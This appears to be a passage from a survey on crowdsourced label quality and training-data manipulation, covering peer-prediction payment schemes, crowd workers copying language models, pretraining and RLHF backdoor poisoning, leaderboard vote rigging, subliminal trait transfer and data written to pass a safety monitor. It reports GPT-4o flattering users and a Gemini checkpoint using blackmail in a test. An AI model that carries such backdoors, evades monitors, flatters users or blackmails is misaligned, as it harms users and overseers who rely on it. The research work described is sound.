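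### Subtracting the agreement that takes no work

Dasgupta and Ghosh solved much of this problem by giving each worker several messages. Two workers gain a point if they agree on a message they both labelled. They lose a point if one worker's label on a second message matches the other's label on a third. Because the second and third messages are different, the penalty estimates how often the two workers' labels would match regardless of content.

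The lazy pair agrees on everything, so its score is 1 − 1 = 0. The careful workers each call 74% of messages wanted and 26% spam, so their labels on different messages match with probability 0.74² + 0.26² = 61.5%. Their score is 0.82 − 0.615, or about 0.20. Workers who choose labels by tossing coins also average zero, even if the coins are biased.

Honest reporting is a worker's best reply to a careful partner. A worker can report the observation, reverse it, always say "wanted" or always say "spam", and any other way of turning an observation into a label is a mixture of these four rules. In the example, the rules score 0.20, −0.20, 0 and 0 respectively, so no mixture beats honest reporting. Dasgupta and Ghosh also proved that careful, honest work is the equilibrium that pays workers the most, even if they differ in ability and treat each message differently.

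If each message takes 2 cents of effort, the customer must pay about 10 cents per point. Scores on single messages can be negative, and preventing negative payments adds 10 cents per message. The incentive also weakens as one answer becomes more common. If only 1% of mail is spam, the careful pair scores 0.013, and the customer must pay $1.58 per point.

The method assumes that there are two possible answers, that workers don't know who their partners are, and that a worker who makes no effort learns nothing about the message. It still has two bad equilibria. In one, everyone is lazy, and a worker who starts reading still scores zero because a lazy partner's labels contain no information. In the other, everyone swaps "spam" and "wanted" and earns as much as honest workers would. Dasgupta and Ghosh showed that even a small chance of a trusted worker labeling each message essentially removes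 both equilibria.

### More than two answers

Suppose workers sort mail into scams, unwanted adverts and wanted messages, and often confuse the first two. Two workers give each pair of labels with these probabilities:

| | Scam | Advert | Wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scam | 12% | 10% | 3% |
| Advert | 10% | 12% | 3% |
| Wanted | 3% | 3% | 44% |

Dasgupta and Ghosh's formula takes how often two workers agree on the same message and subtracts how often they agree on different ones. Honest workers agree 68% and 37.5% of the time, so they score about 0.31. If both report every scam as an advert, they agree 88% and 50% of the time and score 0.38, so they are paid more for not distinguishing scams from adverts.

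Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, proposed correlated agreement, which also rewards near matches. For each pair of labels i and j, it uses the difference

Δ(i, j) = Pr(i and j on the same message) − Pr(i) × Pr(j).

The method counts two labels as agreeing if they occur together more often than chance would explain. "Scam" and "advert" occur together 10% of the time, against 6.25% by chance, so they count as agreeing. Honest workers now score 0.38, and merging the two labels no longer increases their pay.

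Honest workers' expected score is the sum of all the positive differences. Any other strategy's expected score is the sum of a different selection of these differences, so it can't be higher. A worker who ignores the messages has an expected score of zero, because the differences in each row and column add up to zero.

The customer has to know which pairs of labels are positively related, or estimate this from many tasks. Under correlated agreement, workers who merge "scam" and "advert" earn exactly as much as honest workers. Consistent relabelling can also go unpunished.

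Shnayder and colleagues examined 325,523 grades that students on 17 online courses gave each other, covering 104 questions. The condition under which Dasgupta and Ghosh's formula works held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none of those with more. On roughly half of the questions, some grades were related to the others in the same way, so students could have reported them as a single grade without losing pay under correlated agreement. The study tested only the assumptions, as the formula didn't determine anyone's reward.

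### The Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) needs only one question. *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020) describes it as the first such method that doesn't require the customer to know how workers' observations are related. Each worker answers the question and predicts what share of the others will give each answer. An answer earns more if it is more common than the workers predicted.

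In the example with 80% wanted mail, a worker who thinks a message is spam should expect 65% of the others to call it spam, while one who thinks it is wanted should expect only 12% to do so. If the message really is spam, about 90% of workers call it spam, but the geometric average of their predictions is 55%. The answer "spam" therefore earns ln(0.90/0.55), or about 0.5, and "wanted" earns about −1.3. People who hold an opinion expect it to be more common than people who don't hold it do, so they expect their honest answer to be more common than predicted. A second payment rewards accurate predictions.

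The method assumes that workers start with the same beliefs and update them correctly. According to Dasgupta and Ghosh, its guarantee also requires the number of workers per question to grow without limit, which is too expensive for labelling. A later version works with small groups, but workers can get the highest possible reward by all blindly giving the same answer. In the original, workers earn nothing if they all give the same answer and all predict that they will. Shnayder and colleagues doubt that people can predict well what share of workers will give each answer.

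Experiments with people have had mixed results. Gao and colleagues cite three studies in which participants reported truthfully under payments of this general kind, and a 2014 study in which participants colluded on uninformative answers. Shnayder and colleagues point out that one of the favourable studies offered many possible answers, which made it harder for participants to settle on the same one.

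### When everyone can copy the same answer

Workers can also agree by basing their labels on an irrelevant feature that is easy to see. Suppose everyone marks a message as spam if the sender's address has an even number of letters, which is true of half the messages. They always agree on the same message and agree half the time on different ones, so Dasgupta and Ghosh's formula pays them 0.5, well over twice what careful workers earn.

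Gao and colleagues proved that no payment formula based only on workers' reports can rule out workers using an irrelevant cue instead of reading carefully, unless the customer knows in advance what pattern honest reports should follow. The cue might produce exactly the same pattern of agreement as careful reading. Workers would then earn the same either way, and using the cue takes less effort.

A language model supplies such a cue for almost any question. Suppose a model labels 80% of messages correctly, its errors are independent of the workers' errors, and everyone who copies it gets the same answers. Before subtracting the cost of effort, a worker's average score depends on the partner as follows:

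| | Partner reads | Partner copies |
|---|---|---|
| Worker reads | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Worker copies | 0.15 | 0.44 |

Once more than about 15% of potential partners copy, copying has the higher score even if reading costs nothing.

### How many workers use language models

The most direct measurement so far comes from Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with records of 712,930 study submissions from December 2022 to February 2026. ChatGPT had helped with 1.00% of the submissions, and the rate didn't rise over time. But 68% of the workers had used it at least once.

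All 408 used ChatGPT at least weekly, which may make the estimate too high for Prolific as a whole. But it may also be too low, because most also used other AI services, whose histories the researchers didn't have. In a separate survey of 2,500 workers, 11% of those asked directly said they had ever used AI on a study.

Higher estimates often come from single tasks or other platforms. For example, *A Penny for Your Prompts* found a very high rate on Mechanical Turk in one short survey with written answers. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study of a more extreme practice, in which chatbots complete whole surveys. Chatbots appeared to produce about 16% of the Mechanical Turk data, while Sehgal and colleagues put the share at no more than 1% on most platforms.

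*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowds had noticed workers using language models. Their most common clues were writing style and unusually fast completion. Writing style cannot be checked when the answer is a click on "spam" or "wanted", and about half of the assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found included choices, ratings or exact answers. Prolific's detector covers only open-ended questions.

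A 1% copying rate is far too low to make copying profitable in the example, but the rate on Mechanical Turk may be high enough. The workers in these studies weren't paid to agree, and such payment would have given them another reason to copy.

### Paying for what the model doesn't know

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, suggest that the customer ask a language model the same questions, sort the messages by the model's answer, and calculate correlated agreement separately within each group. Among the messages that the model labels spam, workers who copied it all answer "spam", so they agree as often on different messages as on the same one and score zero. Two careful workers still agree more often on the same message than on different ones, because some of the model's answers are wrong, and they score 0.15 in the example.

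Real models vary their answers from one run to the next, so copied labels remain somewhat correlated within each group. Zhang and colleagues found that human labels were still more strongly related to each other than to a model's when the customer and the cheats used the same model, but often not when they used different models. The method also can't rule out workers who raise their score by combining their own opinion with the model's answer.

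Zhang and colleagues tested the method by replacing some of the workers in four real datasets with simulated cheats. Some cheats copied GPT-4, some answered at random, and some nearly always gave the most common answer. The researchers then calculated the probability that a randomly chosen original worker outscored a randomly chosen cheat, which is 50% for a useless method.

| Labels | Correlated agreement | With the model's answers | Dawid and Skene's method |
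|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful comments | 84% | 85% | 81% |
| Offensive comments | 92% | 94% | 89% |
| Toxic comments | 89% | 91% | 85% |
| Preferred chatbot answers | 70% | 85% | 68% |

The large improvement on preferences is encouraging, because a customer who wants people's preferences can't replace the workers with a model. But at 85%, a customer who withheld pay from low scorers would punish many honest people. The incentive also weakens as models improve. If the model in the spam example were right 95% of the time, two careful workers would score only about 0.05.

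### Going back to spot checks

A customer who can check some labels might also pay workers for agreeing with each other. Gao and colleagues proved that, for every general-purpose payment formula of this kind they knew of, the combination requires at least as many checks as paying a flat rate for the unchecked labels.

Suppose every worker copies the model that is right 80% of the time. With a 50-cent bonus and flat pay otherwise, the customer has to check 40% of the messages to make reading worthwhile for a worker. If unchecked messages instead earn 10 cents per point of agreement, a worker who stops copying also loses 2.8 cents on each of them because the others still copy, so the customer has to check 62%.

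*Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) gives a more favourable view of agreement pay. It measures a payment formula by how much spot checking would motivate workers equally well. In simulations, agreement pay was equivalent to only a little spot checking when workers made little effort, because each worker's score depended on other workers' careless labels. This equivalent amount rose quickly as the customer aimed for more effort.

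Spot checks give workers little incentive to read the messages when a model is almost as accurate as they are. If the model is right 88% of the time and a careful worker 90%, reading adds only two percentage points. With a 50-cent bonus, reading would then earn an average of only 1 cent more per message, which doesn't cover 2 cents of effort, even if the customer checked every message. This matters little if the customer only wants correct labels, since it could ask the model itself, but it matters more if the customer wants labels whose errors are independent of the model's.

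### Reputation and repeated work

These formulas assume a single job, but many workers return to the same platform for years, and the prospect of losing future work can motivate them at less expense than a bonus. Suppose a worker labels 1,000 messages, 20 of which are tests, and loses the account with fewer than 15 right. A careful worker passes 99% of the time, and one who guesses on everything passes 2% of the time. If careful reading takes effort worth $20 to the worker, it is a better choice than guessing on everything when keeping the account is worth more than about $21. With 20 tests, the earlier formula would require a bonus of $2.50 for each correct test answer, or about $45 in all. However, a worker can still pass without reading every message, and the threat is weaker if a banned worker can easily open another account.

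Reputation also suits the pattern Sehgal and colleagues found, in which 5% of the workers made 64% of the AI-assisted submissions. Excluding those workers would have lowered the rate of such submissions from 1.00% to 0.40%. A single customer may see too little of each worker to identify this group, so they recommend that platforms combine evidence about each worker across studies. They cite earlier research in which this kind of vetting improved data quality on Mechanical Turk.

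The reputation scores that platforms already use don't do this well, because an approval rate can't identify careless workers if customers approve nearly everything. Customers approved 99.6% of the AI-assisted submissions, about the same as the rest. They approved all 60 of the AI-assisted submissions that had a payment decision and were known to have instructions prohibiting AI. Every participant in *A Penny for Your Prompts* had an approval rate above 98%, including the Mechanical Turk workers it flagged. Of the 44 researchers in Velutharambath and colleagues' survey who had noticed language model use, 39% rejected submissions, 16% flagged or reported workers to the platform, and 30% took no action.

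## Measured manipulation of crowd and user data

Most worst-case bounds concern a teacher who damages a dataset deliberately, rather than a careless worker who does so by accident. Since 2025, researchers have measured how such a teacher can affect language models and public rankings. In several experiments, the bad data made up a tiny share of the total, and ordinary accuracy tests did not detect it.

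### 250 documents at every size

Developers first train a language model on a huge collection of text, a stage called pretraining. Most of the text comes from the public web, so anyone who can publish there may end up contributing to it. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch to find how many planted documents it takes to install a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. In their main experiment, the backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish.

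The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and their training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each model's training data. They measured perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised it by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. Without the trigger, the models wrote normally.

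Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. But clean documents can counteract false ones only on inputs that appear in both, and only the attacker uses the trigger. All the documents that contain it are therefore corrupted, however much other text the developer adds.

None of this contradicts the bounds on average error. At a corruption rate of 0.00016%, the floor for malicious noise already allows a fixed-label rule to be wrong on 1.6 inputs in a million. If one honest prompt in a billion contains the trigger, failing on all of them adds only one in a billion to a model's average error. The bounds assume that future inputs come from the same source as the honest training data, which fails here because an attacker who planted the documents can also make the trigger appear later. The bounds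 for targeted poisoning don't cover this either, since they draw the test case from the honest source. A vote among more than 500 separately trained models could withstand 250 documents in principle, but each model would see only about 0.2% of the data.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how well a fixed number of poisoned examples worked. In another experiment, continued training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor.

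### Getting in and surviving

The 250-document result describes models straight after pretraining. In practice, planted text must get past the developer's filters, and any backdoor it creates must then survive post-training, the later training that turns the model into an assistant.

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated the chance that text planted in public comment sections would enter a training set. They worked offline with archived pages, so no website received planted text. Of 181,857 pages, 3.4% had comments. Text extraction preserved 71.9% of the simulated comments, and 5.5% of the pages carrying them passed the filters for language and quality. Multiplying these rates gives a probability of 0.13% per page. An attacker would therefore have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into a training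 set, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated posting.

The researchers also trained small models on text that favoured one company over a rival. After instruction training on clean data, the smallest model kept about 40% of the resulting bias, while the larger ones kept less than 15%.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found the opposite relationship with size. They poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token pretraining set so that the finished model, acting as an agent on a user's computer, would issue a command chosen by the attacker. They then put the models through three stages of clean post-training. The table shows the share of triggered prompts on which the agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts.

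| Parameters | Trigger that can occur in a user's own request | Rare trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

At 4 billion parameters, the poisoned models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks after pretraining, and the unpoisoned model 58.3%.

The two studies may have found different effects of model size because one planted a preference between two companies and the other planted a rule about a trigger. Other training text about the companies can counteract the preference, while little in the clean data contradicts the rule. The largest models in both studies are far smaller than commercial ones.

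Hu and colleagues' results limit how far the figure of 250 documents generalizes. When they reduced the poison for the rare trigger from 0.1% of the tokens to 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents, the attack's success rate across prompts fell from 20.0% to 1.4% in single training runs. A small fixed number of documents is enough for a simple behaviour measured immediately, but nobody has shown that it is enough for a reliable harmful action after post-training.

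A filter would have to catch nearly every planted document, so Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to control what the agent does. The developer can run the agent in a restricted environment, screen its commands before they run and require human approval for risky ones. These precautions work even if no one knows the trigger.

### Ratings that train the model

Poisoning preference feedback appears to require a larger share of bad data. Rando and Tramèr tested this in 2023 by poisoning the comparisons used for RLHF. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports that they could not create a universal backdoor, one that works on any harmful request, by poisoning less than about 5% of the comparisons. In a set of 100,000, that would be 5,000. One plausible reason is that the poison has to survive two rounds of learning, first in the reward function and then in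 the model.

A user who writes prompts and rates the answers chooses both the input and the label, as in malicious noise, and so has more control than a hired rater, who usually judges answers that someone else selected. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hilel, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) showed that a single user who could only send prompts and vote on the answers could teach a model false facts and insecure coding habits, which then appeared in answers to other people. The experiment did not involve a company's live product.

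Honest ratings caused the best-known failure. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the signal that limited flattery. Offline tests and a trial with a small group of users had looked good, although some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI said it would treat such behavioural problems as grounds for blocking future releases.

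No adversary altered those ratings, and the users probably reported accurately which answers they liked. The mistake was to assume that the labels reflected what the developer wanted the model to learn. If users reward flattery, training on more of their ratings makes the model better at flattering them.

### Votes on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena ranks language models by asking visitors to vote for the better of two anonymous answers. It converts the votes into scores on the Elo scale used in chess. Developers advertise high rankings, so they and their supporters have a motive to cheat.

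Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, showed that keeping models anonymous gives little protection against manipulation. They could identify with more than 95% accuracy which model had written an answer. In an offline simulation, about a thousand votes were enough to change the ranking.

Such a small number of votes can change the ranking because the top models have similar scores. Suppose a model has won half of its 10,000 comparisons and a rival is rated five Elo points higher. An honest evaluator would call the two models equally good, but the ranking places the rival above the first model. Against the same opponents, the rival would win 50.7% of the time, and the first model would reach that share with about 146 extra wins.

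An attacker who votes only on the favoured model must wait for it to appear. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, estimate that it appears in about 1% of comparisons, so the attacker in their example must go through about 14,600 of them. They found that rigging votes on other models too is faster, because the scores are estimated jointly and those votes also shift the favoured model's position. Using about 1.7 million past votes, they showed that a few hundred rigged votes could improve a model's rank.

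Chatbot Arena's operators worked with Huang, Nasr and colleagues on defences. The site already had bot protection, limits on how fast one visitor could vote and checks for malicious users, and the operators began adding logins and further tests for automated visitors. These measures make false votes harder to cast, but a patient attacker with many real accounts could still succeed. Both attacks were simulations, so neither study shows that anyone has rigged the live ranking.

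A developer can also gain even when every vote is honest. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the site before releasing Llama 4. If all 27 were equally good, the best score would exceed their true level by about two standard errors by chance. The site's operators disputed parts of the analysis.

### Raters who usually disagree

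On the social network X, volunteers write short notes that correct or add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. The system, Community Notes, selects notes that raters with opposing views find helpful, because a simple majority vote would let the larger political camp decide which notes appear.

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), who worked on the system at Twitter (now X), described the method in *Birdwatch*. It predicts each rating, where 1 means helpful and 0 means unhelpful, as

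μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ.

Here μ is a general average, iᵤ is the rater's generosity and iₙ is the note's helpfulness. The numbers fᵤ and fₙ place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints, which the algorithm infers from the ratings alone. If a note appeals mainly to one side, the last term explains its good ratings and iₙ stays low. In the basic version of the published algorithm, a note needs an iₙ of at least 0.40 to appear under the post.

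Suppose μ is 0.3, all raters are equally generous and the two camps have viewpoints of +1 and −1. Ninety raters from one camp all find a note helpful and ten from the other all reject it. The note has 90% support, but the averages in the two camps are 1 and 0. Their midpoint is 0.5, which makes iₙ 0.2, and the note doesn't appear. A note that 80% of each camp finds helpful has an iₙ of 0.5 and does appear. (The real algorithm also penalises large values, which this example leaves out.)

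One camp can't get its note published just by adding like-minded partisans, because agreement counts for more when it comes from people who usually disagree. By contrast, a majority of colluding accounts could defeat the earlier methods for judging sources. The protection fails if one person builds up accounts in both camps. X therefore requires a verified phone number and an account at least six months old, and it lets volunteers write notes only after their ratings have matched enough final outcomes.

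The notes that do appear have done well in studies. Allen, Desai and colleagues (2024) checked 205 notes about COVID-19 vaccines and judged 97.5% of them entirely accurate. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues found that people who saw a note were less likely to share the post.

The drawback is that either camp can block a note. If 80% of one camp finds it helpful and the other camp unanimously rejects it, iₙ is only 0.1. In 2024, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group critical of X, examined 283 misleading posts about the US election for which volunteers had written accurate notes. On 209 of them, or 74%, X was not showing the note to all users.

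Balanced crowds can also do well without any such algorithm. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) had 1,128 Mechanical Turk workers rate the accuracy of 207 news articles from their headlines and opening sentences. Three professional fact-checkers researched the same articles. The average rating of a small crowd with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans correlated with the professionals' average about as well as the professionals' ratings correlated with each other. Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) found that, on one language task, labels from about four workers per item were as good as an expert's. The workers in both studies had little reason to mislead anyone, and they worked before chatbots could answer for them. Under those conditions, workers' errors are independent enough for averaging to remove them.

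### Traits that pass between models

Developers increasingly train one model on another's output. The supplier then needs no motive at all to pass on something unwanted.

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a model that it loved owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed every response that was not a plain list of numbers and fine-tuned a second copy of the original model on the rest. The copy then named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. A copy fine-tuned on number lists from a misaligned model, one that tends to give harmful answers, also became misaligned.

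The effect depended on both models starting from the same parameters. Suppose the teacher is the starting model with its parameters shifted by a small amount Δ. On any input, this changes the output by about JΔ, where J records how sensitive the output is to each parameter. One training step towards the teacher's output moves the student's parameters by a positive multiple of JᵀJΔ. To see whether that is towards the teacher, take the inner product with Δ:

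Δ · JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|² ≥ 0.

The student therefore moves towards the teacher, or at least not away, even if the inputs have nothing to do with owls. A student that starts from other parameters has a different J, and the product can then be negative. (The argument covers small steps only.)

Every example in this experiment is a valid answer to its prompt, so the usual assumption of correct labels holds. Under PAC theory, the student should continue number lists well, and it does. But the theory's guarantee applies only to inputs from the training distribution, which does not include questions about animals.

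Later results differ on how robust the effect is. *Homeopathic Learning* cites a finding that replacing a quarter of the data with output from an unbiased teacher nearly eliminates it, and *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes it as apparently brittle. But *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found it in all eight new training tasks it examined. Scores can also transmit a trait. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) trained a student only on its own answers, each scored by a model with a hidden preference, and the student picked up the preference. They detected no transfer when the scoring model was built on a different model.

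Choosing a teacher from another model family may not be enough to prevent this effect. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) modified it to work across different models. It survived 11 defences that act on the data, including paraphrasing every example with another model. They recommend auditing the trained model and examining its internals as well. Changes to training may also help. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026), one modified procedure reduced the transfer while preserving much of the intended learning, whereas paraphrasing prompts often failed. The method in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* prevented transfer without reducing performance on the task.

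Something similar seems to happen outside such experiments. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied a version of Google's Gemini that had been through only the first stage of post-training. It was confused about the date and used blackmail in a highly contrived test. They traced both traits largely to the model that had written its training answers. For some small sets of prompts, having a different model write the answers removed the traits, while deleting the same prompts did not. Engels and Nanda don't know which examples carry the traits.

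### Data written to pass a screen

Developers screen training data for harmful content. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues tested this defence in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026) by having the language model Claude write fine-tuning examples meant to misalign a small experimental model. The examples had to get past a monitor similar to those that Anthropic, Claude's developer, uses in production, and Claude could practise against that monitor. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded, mostly through fiction and role-play.

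Being able to practise against the defence gives the attacker a large advantage. If each attempt had only a 1% chance of both passing the monitor and harming the model, and the attempts were independent, 300 attempts would give a 95% chance of at least one success. Worst-case theory already assumes an adversary who knows the defence this well. Most methods for removing bad data, however, assume that examples which do a lot of harm also look unusual, and that assumption fails here.

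Balcells Obeso and colleagues deliberately favoured the attacker. An outside supplier would not normally be able to practise against the monitor, and screening is only one of Anthropic's defences. The researchers suggest using the successful examples to test and improve future monitors.

### Clean data that strengthens a poison

Adding clean data made little difference in the 250-document study and weakened the hidden trait in some work on subliminal learning. But Clarke and colleagues found cases where adding clean data makes a poison work. In one experiment, a model instructed to answer only in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A student fine-tuned on these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users, the student answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English.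 Training on the 5,000 lists alone for the same number of steps had no such effect.

A spam filter could go wrong in the same way. Suppose a spammer gets some watch adverts marked "wanted", all containing the same odd word. Those labels could mean that users want watch adverts or that they want adverts containing that word. If honest users then report ordinary watch adverts as spam, only the second explanation fits, and the filter learns to let through anything that contains the word.

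Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple regression model. With nₚ poisoned and n꜀ clean examples, the student shows a fraction

L = 1/(1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q n꜀))

of the teacher's trait when the trigger is present. The number q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1, and a and c describe how strongly training resists changing the model's response to the task and to the trigger. With their illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, and q = 1, 5,000 poisoned examples alone transmit 3% of the trait. Adding 5,000 clean examples raises this to 63%, and adding 100,000 raises it to 76%.

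The formula also predicts that, in a training set of fixed size, some mixture of poisoned and clean lists works best. When the researchers kept the total at 30,000 lists, the share of German answers peaked at 59% with 30% of the lists poisoned. There were no German answers when all or none of the lists were poisoned. If the clean examples matched perfectly, the formula would put the peak at about half the lists poisoned. A peak at 30% corresponds to a q of roughly 0.2.

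The effect was smaller but more worrying in a test with examples of cheating on tasks. These came with an instruction to do whatever passed the grading, a technique meant to stop the cheating from spreading to other situations. Under that instruction, the student gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time before training and 6.7% after training on these examples alone. When four fifths of the examples were clean, the rate rose to 15.7%. Under a normal instruction it was 4.5%.

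Adding correct examples can't break the guarantee on average error for a learner such as ERM when the target is in its class. That part of the theory holds here, since the German-speaking student behaved normally for everyone but Michael. But fine-tuned models are clearly not insertion-stable, because adding correct examples enlarged the set of prompts they answered incorrectly. A buyer who tests a supplier's data by training on it alone could find it harmless and still end up with a backdoor after mixing it with other data.

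The experiments used two small language models and an image classifier, with purpose-built data. The poisoning usually worked only when the clean examples resembled the poisoned ones, and replacing all the clean number lists with general instructions eliminated the German answers. With 100,000 clean lists, the student still needed about 500 poisoned ones to learn to answer in German. Clarke and colleagues suggest that developers remove or standardise features that identify a source, such as its templates or tags, before mixing data from several suppliers. They have not yet tested this, but deleting the names from all the number lists also eliminated the German answers.
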